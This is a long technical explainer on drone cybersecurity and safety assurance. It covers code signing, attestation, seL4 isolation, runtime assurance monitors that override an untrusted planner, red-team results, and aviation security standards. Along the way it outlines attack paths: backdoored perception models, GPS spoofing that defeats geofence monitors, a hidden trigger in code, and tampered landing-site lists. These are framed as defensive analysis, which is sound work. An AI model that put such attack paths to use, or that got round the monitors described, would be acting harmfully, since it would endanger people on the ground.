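Trained models are harder to reproduce than ordinary programs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each training run, and the small differences grow over millions of steps. Two runs can therefore produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Developers can fix the order, which slows training somewhat, but even if the weights then match exactly, both models could contain a backdoor from the training data.

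### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, an operator can check what an aircraft is running before allowing it to take off. As the aircraft starts, a security chip combines a hash of each file with a running value:

new value = H(old value, H(file))

Here H is the hash function. Changing any file, or the order in which the files load, changes the final value. The operator's server sends the aircraft a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final value. The server compares the signed final value with the one expected for the approved software. The random number prevents a compromised aircraft from reusing an answer it gave before the attack.

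The operator's server can compare measurements of each drone's files with a list of approved versions. This check exposes an altered file even if the drone has no secure boot, and it can find the same change on hundreds of drones in one morning. It doesn't reveal changes made in memory after the measurement. A malicious update would also pass if the manufacturer had signed it and added it to the list, and an attacker who controlled the server could make the check accept anything.

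Attestation can also cover mission data. If the chip measures the route, the no-fly zones and the thresholds, the server can compare them with values from a separate dispatch system. This would detect a route altered at the ground station, unless the attacker had also compromised the dispatch system. The expected value changes with each mission, so this requires an extra check before every flight.

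### Country of origin

All these measures depend on the manufacturer being honest. A government that can order a manufacturer to sign a malicious update can defeat code signing, secure boot and rollback protection, and the manufacturer's own attestation server would report no problem. This is the best argument for restricting drones by country of origin.

In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the radio authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Models already authorised remained legal. In January 2026 the commission exempted some products until the start of 2027, including drones on a Pentagon list of vetted models and products that meet the Buy American standard, which generally requires at least 65% of component costs to be domestic.

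Vetting for the Pentagon list includes a cybersecurity review, which can find flaws in the software version reviewers examine. The other exemption, based on the share of domestic component costs, provides no information about the code, since a drone with American-made motors and frames can run software from anywhere.

The 2026 incidents also involved suppliers from countries friendly to their customers. Quantum Systems is a German company that sells to the German armed forces, and CubePilot is Australian. A rule based on origin would have let a buyer who trusted those countries use either supplier, yet attackers reached the update server of one and the domain of the other. Origin affects who could compel a manufacturer to sign something, but an operator who wants to know what a particular file does still has to examine the source, the build and the file itself. If a manufacturer in a distrusted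 country let outsiders reproduce its builds, its drone would come with better evidence about its current software than a domestic drone with secret code, although the buyer would still depend on that manufacturer for the next update.

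## Limiting the damage from a compromised decision function

Signatures, attestation and careful training reduce the chance that a drone flies with corrupted decision software, but a backdoor or a malicious signed update can get past them. Engineers can therefore assume that the planner will eventually issue a harmful command, and design the rest of the aircraft to limit the consequences. Isolation restricts which programs and data an intruder can reach from the planner. Runtime assurance overrides planner commands that would take the aircraft past a safety limit.

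### How a small kernel separates programs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware. The Linux kernel also contains drivers and network software, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in a Wi-Fi driver may gain control of every program on the computer. A microkernel contains only a few basic functions, such as scheduling programs, assigning memory and passing messages. Drivers run outside it, with no more privileges than other programs.

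seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A program running on it can use a region of memory, a device or a message channel only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to that object with a set of permitted actions. On the landing drone, the perception program could hold capabilities to read the camera and send messages to the planner, but none for the memory that stores the geofence. An attacker who took over perception could then send the planner false messages but could not change the geofence.

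*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of the seL4 kernel, describes their mathematical proofs about it. These computer-checked proofs show that the C code does only what its specification predicts, and that no program can gain more access than the original policy allows or change data without the policy's permission. A further proof covers reading data without permission, but it excludes timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as expected and that the designer chose a sensible policy. If the policy lets the perception software write to the geofence, seL4 will follow the policy and allow the write.

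Existing software can run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux, while the seL4 microkernel isolates that machine from the rest of the system. However, Shrestha and colleagues describe microkernels and similar techniques as largely unexplored for drones.

### Commands that isolation lets through

A planner has to be able to send commands to the autopilot, so an attacker who takes over the planner can send them too. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) combined seL4 with a monitor called DATUM that checks each command. They assumed that the attacker controls the ground control station, and so can send properly authenticated commands, and has also compromised the drone's network software but not the autopilot.

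One design uses seL4 to run the network software and the autopilot in separate virtual machines. The network side decodes each MAVLink message and writes it to a small area of shared memory. A process on the autopilot side reads the message, and DATUM checks it against a set of rules before the autopilot receives it. Without this isolation, an attacker with full control of the drone's operating system could bypass the check and send commands straight to the autopilot.

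The researchers tested three kinds of valid but harmful command:

- PX4 accepts a maximum pitch rate of up to 1,800 degrees a second. Earlier research had shown that 221 degrees a second, one above the default limit, can crash a drone if two other pitch settings are high. DATUM checks the settings in combination.
- ArduPilot's documentation says that a drone should open its parachute only when it is above a minimum height and not climbing, but earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce this. DATUM blocks the command unless the conditions hold.
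- A ground station announces how many waypoints it will send, and some software mishandles a different number. In one reported incident, waypoints from an earlier mission reappeared during a later one. DATUM requires exactly the announced number, without repeats.

DATUM detected all three attacks when the researchers sent it the messages. The rules therefore work against the attacks they were written for, but the test does not estimate how many other harmful commands would pass. Writing the rules is also difficult. The paper's sample formula for the pitch limit multiplies three settings, one of which is zero by default, so taken literally it would limit a drone with default settings to a pitch rate of zero.

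The protection adds some delay and uses more memory:

| Setup | ArduPilot delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 delay | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

Measurement error could account for the increase in ArduPilot's delay. PX4's delay rose almost sevenfold, but a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers only 9 centimetres in the extra 6 milliseconds. Nearly all of that increase came from isolation, and the researchers blame their method of passing data between the virtual machines, which they think they could improve. They ran the tests in simulation on a 16-core computer, so the delays might be longer on a drone's smaller processor.

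Strict rules can also block a useful command. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute outside the normal conditions to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

### The HACMS programme

The isolation in that study follows an approach from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its air-vehicle project ran from 2012 to 2017 and used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

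DARPA hired professional attackers, known as a red team, to test both aircraft. They came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016). In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report that the helicopter's original software had been designed for safety but not security, and that the red team compromised it within an hour. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

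Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages. They first moved all of it into one virtual machine on seL4, which added no protection but prepared for the next stage. Next, they split it into separate parts and rewrote the most critical ones, including communication and encryption, in a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine.

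The red team had the source code, the design documents and the results of the developers' analyses. For the final tests, the developers also gave it full control of the virtual machine running the camera software, to simulate a successful attack on that software. In February 2017, the helicopter came under two attacks while flying with a safety pilot on board. One used a virus on a USB device, designed to spread from the data-logging software. The other used malicious camera software to try to change the waypoints and send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Both attacks failed, and the safety pilot did not touch the controls.

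The quadcopter demonstration two months later included an attack on a deliberately vulnerable version. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes how the attackers broke out of the camera's virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys and landed the drone in "hostile territory". They could not reach the keys on the secure version. They crashed its camera software by flooding the virtual machine with copies of a program, but the drone kept flying and the operator restarted the camera within seconds.

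The red team found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. This is strong evidence for isolation, because the team started with the source code and control of a program on board, which few real attackers would have. But the result does not cover the parts of the helicopter that Boeing left unchanged, and the published accounts come mostly from the organisations that built or funded the system. DARPA (2025) claims that nobody has successfully hacked the system since. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed when the agency let them attack the quadcopter in 2021, according to a post on seL4's mailing list (Gernot, 2021).

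HACMS did not try to stop harmful commands from authorised users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that a military operator may order anything, including a crash, and saw no straightforward defence if an attacker could pose as that operator. The isolated camera software could also still send false data through its permitted channel. On the quadcopter, that channel carried only boxes marking the position of coloured objects. If a landing drone had the same channel, compromised perception software could send a correctly formatted list of boxes that left out a child on the lawn.

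### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance judges a command by its effect on the aircraft, whether the cause is a bug, a backdoor or an intruder. Researchers proposed an early version in 1998 under the name Simplex. The current industry standard, F3269, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its architecture works as follows on a delivery drone:

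1. The planner, which is the untrusted function, proposes a velocity.
2. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values, such as a heading of 500 degrees, and for measurements that contradict one another.
3. A safety monitor uses the checked data to determine whether the drone is approaching a limit.
4. A switch normally passes the planner's command to the autopilot. If the monitor detects danger, the switch passes a command from a trusted fallback instead, such as "brake and hover".
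5. When the danger has passed, the monitor may return control to the planner.

For this to work, the aircraft must always remain in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. Let S be the set of safe states, and R the smaller set from which the fallback can keep the aircraft inside S. A drone one metre from a wall is still in S, but if it is approaching at 15 metres a second, it is no longer in R because no fallback can stop it in time. The monitor should therefore allow a command u only if

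next(x, u) ∈ R

where x is the current state and next(x, u) is any state the aircraft could reach before the monitor can act again. If the drone starts in R, each permitted command leaves it in R. When the monitor rejects a command, the drone is still in R and the fallback can take over. By repeating this argument at every step, engineers can show that the drone stays safe without knowing anything about how the planner works.

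The argument depends on the monitor and the fallback both working in every situation the drone encounters. ASTM defines the system's coverage as

coverage = (states covered by some fallback) ∩ (states covered by some monitor)

and prohibits use of the system outside it. Suppose the fallback can hover in winds of up to 12 metres a second, but the monitor's height sensor is reliable only above 5 metres. The covered region is then flight above 5 metres in winds below 12 metres a second, so the last part of a landing needs another monitor or a different safety argument.

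The trusted parts must also meet the design assurance level that the planner's function would otherwise need, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's revision. The planner doesn't have to meet that level, so a developer can use a learned planner that would be hard to certify on its own. The standard warns against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed planner. It also requires developers to account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and recommends preventing rapid switching between the planner and the fallback.

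Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which ASTM says is in service on US Air Force F-16s, uses this approach. It treats the pilot as the untrusted function because a pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control when the flight path is clear of terrain. Developers have also adapted it to light aircraft and drones. Runtime assurance suits ground-collision avoidance well because the danger is easy to define and the fallback is obvious. However, the system is meant to prevent accidents, so its use on F-16s doesn't show how well it would resist an attacker who falsified its data.

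### A geofence example

Suppose a corrupted planner sends the drone straight at its geofence at 15 metres a second. The monitor must begin braking early enough to stop the drone before the boundary. The margin it needs is

margin = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

where v is speed, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration and e is the largest expected position error. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres before braking and 15² / 10 = 22.5 metres while braking, a total of 27 metres. A possible position error of 5 metres raises the margin to 32 metres.

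If the rule acted only after the drone crossed the boundary, as PX4's basic geofence does, the drone would stop 27 metres outside it. A monitor with the 32-metre margin keeps the drone inside, whether the planner has a programming error, a backdoor or a false waypoint.

The margin depends on speed, so a monitor that recalculates it lets a slow drone fly closer to the boundary. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs a margin of only 9 metres. The margin also depends on conditions. If a tailwind reduces the drone's deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 47 metres at full speed, and a monitor still using a 32-metre margin could let it stop 15 metres outside the boundary.

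An attacker who spoofs the satellite signal can defeat this monitor. Suppose spoofing makes the drone's estimated position 50 metres further inside the boundary than its true position. When the monitor calculates that 32 metres remain, the drone is already 18 metres outside. The drone brakes correctly and stops 27 metres later, 45 metres beyond the boundary.

### When the monitor relies on the same sensors

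The spoofed position defeats the geofence because the planner and the monitor use the same position estimate. A wider margin is a poor solution. Allowing for an extra 50 metres of error would raise the margin from 32 to 82 metres. In a circular flight area with a radius of 200 metres, this would reduce the area the drone could use at full speed from 71% to 35% of the total. An attacker could also shift the position by more than 50 metres.

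A better solution is to give the monitor its own source of position, such as a camera that measures movement over the ground. If the monitor triggers the fallback whenever the two sources differ by more than 10 metres, an attacker who controls only the satellite signal can cause an undetected error of at most 10 metres plus the error of the second source. The second source's error may grow during a long flight. The fallback must not depend on the false satellite position.

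Shared sensors are a harder problem for landing. If the monitor and the planner both use the perception model's list of people, both will miss anyone the model misses. A separate model might make different mistakes, but it would be almost as hard to verify as the first, and the monitor would no longer be simple.

Developers can avoid the need to recognise people by monitoring something easier to measure. For example, a monitor with a laser scanner could make the drone reject any landing spot with an object more than 15 centimetres high. That would prevent many injuries, including some caused by a backdoored camera model, although the drone would also reject spots with shrubs or garden chairs. The monitor could still miss someone lying flat in long grass.

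### When the attacker reaches the monitor

A monitor running on the same Linux system as the planner provides little protection against an intruder who takes control of that system. Isolating the monitor from the planner's system prevents this, and running it on a separate computer separates the two even more clearly. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2015), in *Security Engineering Project*, put a monitor called Sentinel on separate hardware in a small research drone. In flight tests in October 2014, they simulated a gradual shift in GPS position, changes to the waypoints and attacks on the camera's controls. They report that Sentinel protected the drone, but they had designed both the attacks and the defence.

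A monitor on separate hardware still has to receive data. Nagarajan and colleagues emphasise that unverified data must not be able to corrupt the monitor, so the code that reads the planner's messages needs as much scrutiny as the monitor's safety calculations.

An attacker with access to the update system could replace the monitor. Developers can make this harder by signing the monitor with a different key and requiring physical access to install it. This is practical because a monitor should change much less often than a planner. F3269 is meant to let developers update the untrusted function after approval with few changes to that approval, so most updates need not change the monitor.

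### When the fallback is dangerous

The German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone ends the flight if the aircraft breaches its geofence, to keep it from flying over populated areas. Ending the flight makes sense over empty fields but could kill someone if the aircraft is over a busy street. Hovering is safer until the battery runs down.

An attacker can also trigger a fallback, as in the forced fail-safe landings that Dash and colleagues suggested. A more sensitive monitor would make this easier.

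Developers can provide several fallbacks and have the monitor choose the one with the lowest risk for the drone's current location. An operator could also select fenced landing sites before the flight and store them where the planner cannot alter them. If the nearest site is 1.2 kilometres away and the drone flies at 15 metres a second, getting there takes 80 seconds. The descent takes another 40 seconds, so the monitor must take over while at least two minutes of battery time remain, plus a margin for wind. Reserving this battery time shortens the drone's useful range, and an operator who can't find enough suitable sites along a route would have to avoid it.

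### Harm within the permitted limits

If the false delivery address from the earlier mission-file example is inside the geofence, a monitor that checks only the boundary, height, speed and obstacles won't detect it. Isolation doesn't help either if the address arrived through an authorised channel.

The monitor could check the drone's position against the customer's order in flight, blocking the release unless the drone was within 10 metres of coordinates that the order system had sent directly to the monitor. But each such rule requires the monitor to handle more information about the mission, which makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

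Some harmful actions are difficult to rule out with a limit. A camera drone can film through a bedroom window from airspace where it may lawfully inspect the roof, and a rule strict enough to prevent the filming might also prevent the inspection. Developers can still use a monitor to rule out the most severe outcomes, such as flying into an airport's approach path, and rely on access controls and flight records to deter or investigate misuse within the permitted area.

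## What existing software and security standards require

A monitor that overrides a corrupted planner depends on its own software working correctly, so someone has to check that software before the aircraft flies. Civil aviation has two families of standards for this. The older one covers unintentional errors in design and programming, and the newer one, which dates from the 2010s, covers deliberate attacks. Makers of large aeroplanes follow both. Whether a drone maker has to follow both depends on the drone's approval route.

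### From the worst failure to a design assurance level

Two standards from SAE International, an engineering body, determine how rigorously a developer has to work. ARP4761A describes how to assess safety, and ARP4754B describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems based on that assessment. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations on applying that standard but no regulatory requirements.

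Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, a list of the aircraft's functions, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. If the landing drone's planner finds no landing site and warns the operator, the operator can still intervene. If it picks a crowded playground without warning, people may die. The worst effect sets the function's design assurance level, and the software that performs the function normally inherits that level. DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, then lists the objectives that the software's developer must meet:

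| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives needing independent verification | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition shown to affect the outcome |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision tested both ways |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement run |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 | None |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | 0 | None |

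On a large aeroplane, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can use the failure rates of motors and sensors to estimate such figures for those parts. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, so the standards rely on rigorous development instead of a failure rate.

If a catastrophe requires two independent functions to go wrong, ARP4754B lets the developer build both to level B instead of the stricter level A. The reasoning is that separate teams writing separate programs are unlikely to make the same mistake.

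### One requirement under DO-178C

Suppose a drone's planner is required to reject any landing site with a detected person within 5 metres. Under DO-178C, the developer breaks this requirement into more detailed ones, writes code for each, and records the links between them. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

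Testers derive the tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs. They would place a person at 4.9 metres and at 5.1 metres, then try a negative distance and a missing value. Structural coverage measures how much of the code these tests exercised. Any code they missed needs an explanation. Either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

Configuration control means identifying every version of the requirements, code and tests, and tying each change to an approval. It also covers what DO-178C calls a "parameter data item", a separate file that changes the software's behaviour without changing the program, such as one containing the 0.3 threshold for detecting people. The developer has to verify the file's contents and control its versions. If someone changed the threshold to 0.9 before approval, a reviewer comparing the file with the requirements should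 notice.

### A trigger hidden in ordinary code

These checks can expose deliberate tampering, although their purpose is to find mistakes. Suppose the drone reads numbered tags on the ground to find its base, and a dishonest programmer writes

clear = (score < 0.3) or (tag = 7731)

where "score" is the model's confidence that a person is present. The drone will treat any lawn with tag 7731 on it as empty. Two ordinary tests, both without the tag, might use scores of 0.1 and 0.8. They run the whole statement and produce both possible outcomes, so they satisfy the coverage rules for levels C and B.

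Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. Showing this for the tag requires testing a score of 0.8 once with tag 7731 and once without it. No requirement calls for the test with the tag, so the coverage report shows a gap, and the developer has to explain why the condition exists. At levels B and C, the condition is found only if a reviewer compares the line with its requirement and asks why the condition is there.

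Structural coverage can't find a backdoor in a trained model. Every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so testing a few images can run all the code without revealing a backdoor in the weights. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is developing separate objectives for machine learning, including some for security.

### Why these checks don't assume an adversary

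A programmer who can also edit the requirements could add a false one for tag 7731, perhaps describing the tag as a maintenance feature. The code, tests and coverage would then be consistent with the requirements. Independent verification makes this harder because a second person has to accept the false requirement, but DO-178C doesn't require anyone to consider whether a colleague is lying.

Checks on loaded files have a similar limitation. Developers often protect a file with a 32-bit checksum, which misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases but doesn't stop an attacker, who can recompute it after changing the file. A hash published beside a download has the same weakness. Tests of abnormal inputs also differ from attacks. A tester might give the planner a list with one landing site too many, whereas an attacker may spend months constructing a list that lets them take control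 of the program reading it.

The allowance for independent functions also fails if both functions receive updates from the same server, because an intruder on that server can replace both level B programs at once, even if neither program contains errors.

FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed US regulation, similarly describes the existing US airworthiness rules as inadequate for the vulnerabilities that increased connectivity creates. The rules it lists include 25.1309, the main safety rule for systems on large aeroplanes.

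### What counts as an attack

Regulators use the term "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" for the attacks that airworthiness security covers. The FAA defines it as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because a person has accessed, used, disclosed, denied, disrupted, modified or destroyed information or aircraft system interfaces without authorisation. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

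Some attacks on the landing drone fit this definition better than others:

| Attack | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A malicious update or an altered landing-site list | Yes, someone has modified information without authorisation |
| Jamming the satellite signal | No, the definition excludes it |
| Spoofing the satellite signal | Probably, because the FAA lists digital GPS data as a source of vulnerabilities |
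| Cutting a sensor's wires | No, this is a physical attack |
| A printed pattern that hides a person from the camera | Unclear, because the attacker never touches the aircraft's electronics |

The printed pattern matters most for a drone that chooses its own landing spot. An applicant could reasonably argue that the pattern is not an electronic interaction and leave it out of the security assessment. The safety assessment would then have to cover it, but engineers doing that assessment would look for patterns that occur by accident.

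An attack must also threaten safety to fall within the airworthiness process. The scope of DO-356, a US standard on security methods, excludes the protection of business interests, according to GlobalSpec, which catalogues engineering standards. The FAA similarly leaves passengers' credit card data to other rules unless the device that handles them could affect the aeroplane. For example, the process may not cover a thief who changes a file so that a drone lands in an empty field where he can steal it, but it does cover the same change if the false landing site is a playground.

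### The security standards and their revisions

The European standards body EUROCAE and its US counterpart RTCA publish equivalent documents under different numbers. EASA's *Regulations & Standards* (2022) describes ED-202 as the "what" of the process and ED-203 as the "how". ED-204 covers what manufacturers and operators do to maintain security after an aircraft enters service.

| Standard | Subject | Latest revision |
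|---|---|---|
| ED-202 / DO-326 | Activities and evidence for certification | B, 2024 |
| ED-203 / DO-356 | Methods for assessing and reducing security risk | A, 2018 |
| ED-204 / DO-355 | Security in operation, support and maintenance | A, 2020 |

The revision of ED-202 mainly concerns changes to existing designs. EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024) expands the guidance on analysing a change's impact and adds a questionnaire for that analysis. During consultation, EUROCAE (2024) explained that applicants needed a minimum set of activities for changes that introduce a security threat to a product certified before security requirements existed. An example would be adding a mobile data connection to an older drone.

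EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) connects these standards to European certification. EASA's certification rules require protection against electronic attacks that could harm safety, and AMC 20-42 describes one way to show compliance. Applicants may use another way if EASA accepts it.

AMC 20-42 recognises ED-202A, the 2014 version, rather than the latest revision, ED-202B. A post on EASA's website in July 2026 still listed ED-202A as the recognised version (Papageorgiou, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*). An applicant who wants to use ED-202B should therefore agree this with EASA first. EUROCAE's *ER-042* (2026) answers industry's questions about applying ED-202B and ED-203A, but these answers do not affect compliance.

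### A false landing-site list

Suppose a drone maker applies AMC 20-42's risk assessment to the threat that someone will replace the landing drone's list of emergency landing sites with a malicious file. The details of the drone's protection below are invented.

The applicant first describes the security environment, meaning the people, organisations and procedures outside the aircraft that its security depends on. Here a map supplier provides possible sites, the operator's planning server turns them into a list, and a ground control station uploads the list to the mission computer. The assessment assumes that the operator controls who can log in to the server. The applicant has to record this assumption because any conclusions based on it would no longer hold if it were false.

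The main asset is the landing-site list, whose integrity needs protection. The program that reads the list also needs protection, because a malformed file could exploit a flaw in the program. Ghazanfari and colleagues list similar threats to the navigation databases of air taxis, including tampering during upload and false data about landing places and obstacles.

The attack paths come next. EASA's guidance on organisational security defines an attack path as the path, interface and actions by which an attacker carries out an attack (*AMC & GM to the Articles of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645*). In one path for the drone, an intruder uses a stolen password to enter the planning server, replaces the coordinates of a fenced depot with those of a playground, and waits until a drone has to land.

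The safety effect is that the drone descends onto children. Its camera should detect them, but the applicant can't assume it always will, so the applicant classes the effect as catastrophic. The existing protection is a password and a checksum. An attacker could obtain the password with one convincing email and can recompute the checksum. AMC 20-42 defines risk as the combination of the severity of the effect and the difficulty of the attack. This risk is clearly unacceptable because the effect is catastrophic and the attack requires only a stolen password.

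The applicant therefore adds a master list of approved landing sites. Two employees must sign every change to it on a computer separate from the planning server. An isolated monitor on the drone stores the list and rejects any site that isn't on it. The planning server can still choose among the approved sites but can't add new ones.

| Attack path | With a password and checksum | With the master list |
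|---|---|---|
| Stolen password for the planning server | The attacker can choose any site | The attacker can choose only an approved site |
| False site from the map supplier | The server may pass it on automatically | Two employees must also approve it |
| Malformed list that exploits the mission computer | The attacker must find a flaw in the program that reads the list | The same flaw still works, but the monitor limits the landing to approved sites |
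| Two dishonest employees | One of them is enough | They can approve the playground |

AMC 20-42 requires evidence that the protection works, from a combination of analysis, reviews, inspections and tests of how the system handles hostile input. It also requires testing from an attacker's perspective where necessary. For the drone, testers could change one digit of a signed coordinate, load last year's list with its genuine signature, and submit a list with a million entries. A separate team with an administrator's account on the planning server could then spend a month trying to bring a drone down outside the approved sites.

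This team might find a problem the applicant missed, such as an intruder on the planning server being able to send 30 drones to the same approved site at once, where they could collide. The applicant would have to limit how many drones can use a site and repeat the assessment, because AMC 20-42 requires applicants to continue until all remaining risks are acceptable.

Even then, two employees could conspire, an attacker could compromise the signing computer, or a town could build a playground on an approved site. The applicant can justify accepting these risks or add further measures, such as monthly visits to each site. Under AMC 20-42, the acceptable level of risk can depend on the type of aircraft. For example, a risk with a major safety effect may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter.

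This security assessment has no numerical target comparable to the one failure in a billion hours used in safety assessments. Two competent teams could disagree about how hard it is to compromise the signing computer, and flight data could not settle the disagreement. The process is most useful for finding attack paths and making someone justify each one left open. Its final judgement of whether the risk is acceptable is less objective than the safety figure.

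### After the aircraft enters service

The applicant also has to tell operators how to maintain the protection. For the drone, the instructions would cover who holds the signing keys, how to replace a lost key and how to audit changes to the master list. RTCA's *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness* (2020) covers this stage.

Under AMC 20-42, an operator should report security occurrences to the designer, who investigates them and informs the authority if the aircraft may be unsafe. For ordinary fault reports, the designer should also consider whether an attack caused the fault. If a drone lands at the wrong site, for example, someone should check for an attack before attributing the landing to operator error.

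Authorities can order changes to aircraft already in service. In February 2026 the FAA published a directive requiring locks on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aeroplanes to prevent unauthorised access, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Canada had issued its own directive 13 months earlier, and the FAA had sent one directly to owners and operators before publishing the rule.

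A security flaw in level A code is slow to fix because the developer has to change the requirements or code, repeat the affected reviews and tests, and show that nothing else has broken. Releasing the fix without these checks could introduce a new safety fault, but the flaw stays open until they are done. Developers can reduce this conflict by putting the code that handles outside data in an isolated part with a lower assurance level, which they can update more quickly.

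### Part-IS and the organisations behind the aircraft

AMC 20-42 is used to assess products, but the attackers who put a false update on Quantum Systems' server broke into a company. In civil aviation, a set of European rules called Part-IS addresses that kind of problem. It requires organisations to identify security risks that could affect aviation safety, detect and assess incidents, respond to them and recover.

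Part-IS has applied since 16 October 2025 to organisations under Delegated Regulation 2022/1645, mainly aircraft designers, manufacturers and aerodrome operators. Since 22 February 2026 it has also applied to the organisations and authorities under Implementing Regulation 2023/203, including airlines and maintenance companies.

EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.I.OR* (2023) lists an internal reporting scheme in its contents. In the QBase incident, someone reportedly noticed an unscheduled update. A reporting scheme gets an observation like that to someone who can stop the update before other customers install it.

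For the landing-site list, Part-IS would apply to the manufacturer's signing computer and the accounts of the people who use it. An aircraft assessment typically assumes that these are secure. The two sets of rules work together only if the organisation's security team knows what the aircraft's designers assumed. EASA also points to ED-201A, a standard on sharing security risk along a supply chain, which would help decide whether the map supplier or the operator has to check a new site.

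### The unfinished American rule

The FAA has handled aircraft cybersecurity case by case since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787. It writes special conditions, which are rules for a particular design, when its general regulations don't cover a new feature. Between 2013 and 2022 it issued 68 sets of these conditions for cybersecurity, each taking about 170 hours of staff time.

On 21 August 2024 the FAA proposed permanent rules with much the same content. Manufacturers of large aeroplanes, engines and propellers would have to identify and assess the risks from electronic attack, reduce them as necessary, and give operators instructions for maintaining the protection. The proposal leaves out small aeroplanes and helicopters because the FAA considers the existing rules for them sufficient, so it would not create a security standard for delivery drones. EASA's 2020 rules cover both small aeroplanes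 and helicopters.

The FAA's proposed rule was very probably still unfinished in late November 2026. The agency had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval by 1 June, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, still described the rule as a proposal on 16 July. FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 24 November, doesn't list it among the final rules published since mid-September.

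In the meantime, the FAA continues to issue special conditions. *Special Conditions* (2026) covers a Honeywell system that connects the Boeing 757-200's previously isolated electronics to outside networks. It requires protection against unauthorised access, an assessment of threats, and procedures for keeping the safeguards effective. Large aeroplanes are therefore still subject to security requirements despite the delay. GAO found that the FAA's current practice, together with the proposed rule, matches the main federal and industry practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. However, manufacturers lack a single published rule that they can design to before the FAA has examined their aircraft.

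### When the attacker's job gets easier

A security assessment depends partly on how difficult an attack would be at the time, so it can go out of date. A motor's failure rate stays roughly the same unless the motor or its use changes, but an attack may become easier even if the aircraft does not change. AI systems that search software for flaws make this problem worse because they can reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs.

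If an expert would need 26 weeks to find a usable flaw in the program that reads the landing-site list, and better tools halve that time every six months, the same work would take less than three days after three years. The halving time is an assumption, but even much slower progress would matter for a drone that flies for ten years.

Faster bug-finding doesn't help an attacker much in guessing a well-made signing key, and an attacker who needs physical access to a locked computer still has to get into the building. A security assessment therefore stays valid longer if it relies on strong cryptography, isolation and the removal of unnecessary connections than if it relies mainly on few people having the skill to find a flaw.

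Under AMC 20-42, the applicant should assess new threats after certification that earlier assessments didn't foresee. If one creates an unacceptable risk, the applicant should tell operators and the authority what they need to do about it. For example, the drone maker could give the latest AI tools to the team that attacked the planning server and see whether a month's work now takes a day.

Reassessment works only if it happens often enough, and AMC 20-42 sets no interval. If reviews are T months apart, a fix takes D months to reach the fleet, and the attacker's effort halves every h months, then the effort can fall between one review and the next installed fix by a factor of

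2^((T + D)/h)

If h is six months, reviews are yearly and fixes take six months to install, the factor is 8, and the 26 weeks of work an attack needs could shrink to just over three before the drones receive better protection. With reviews every three months and fixes installed within one month, the factor is about 1.6, and the attack would still take more than 16 weeks. Each review must also add enough protection to restore the lost margin, because re-signing the old assessment doesn't slow an attacker.

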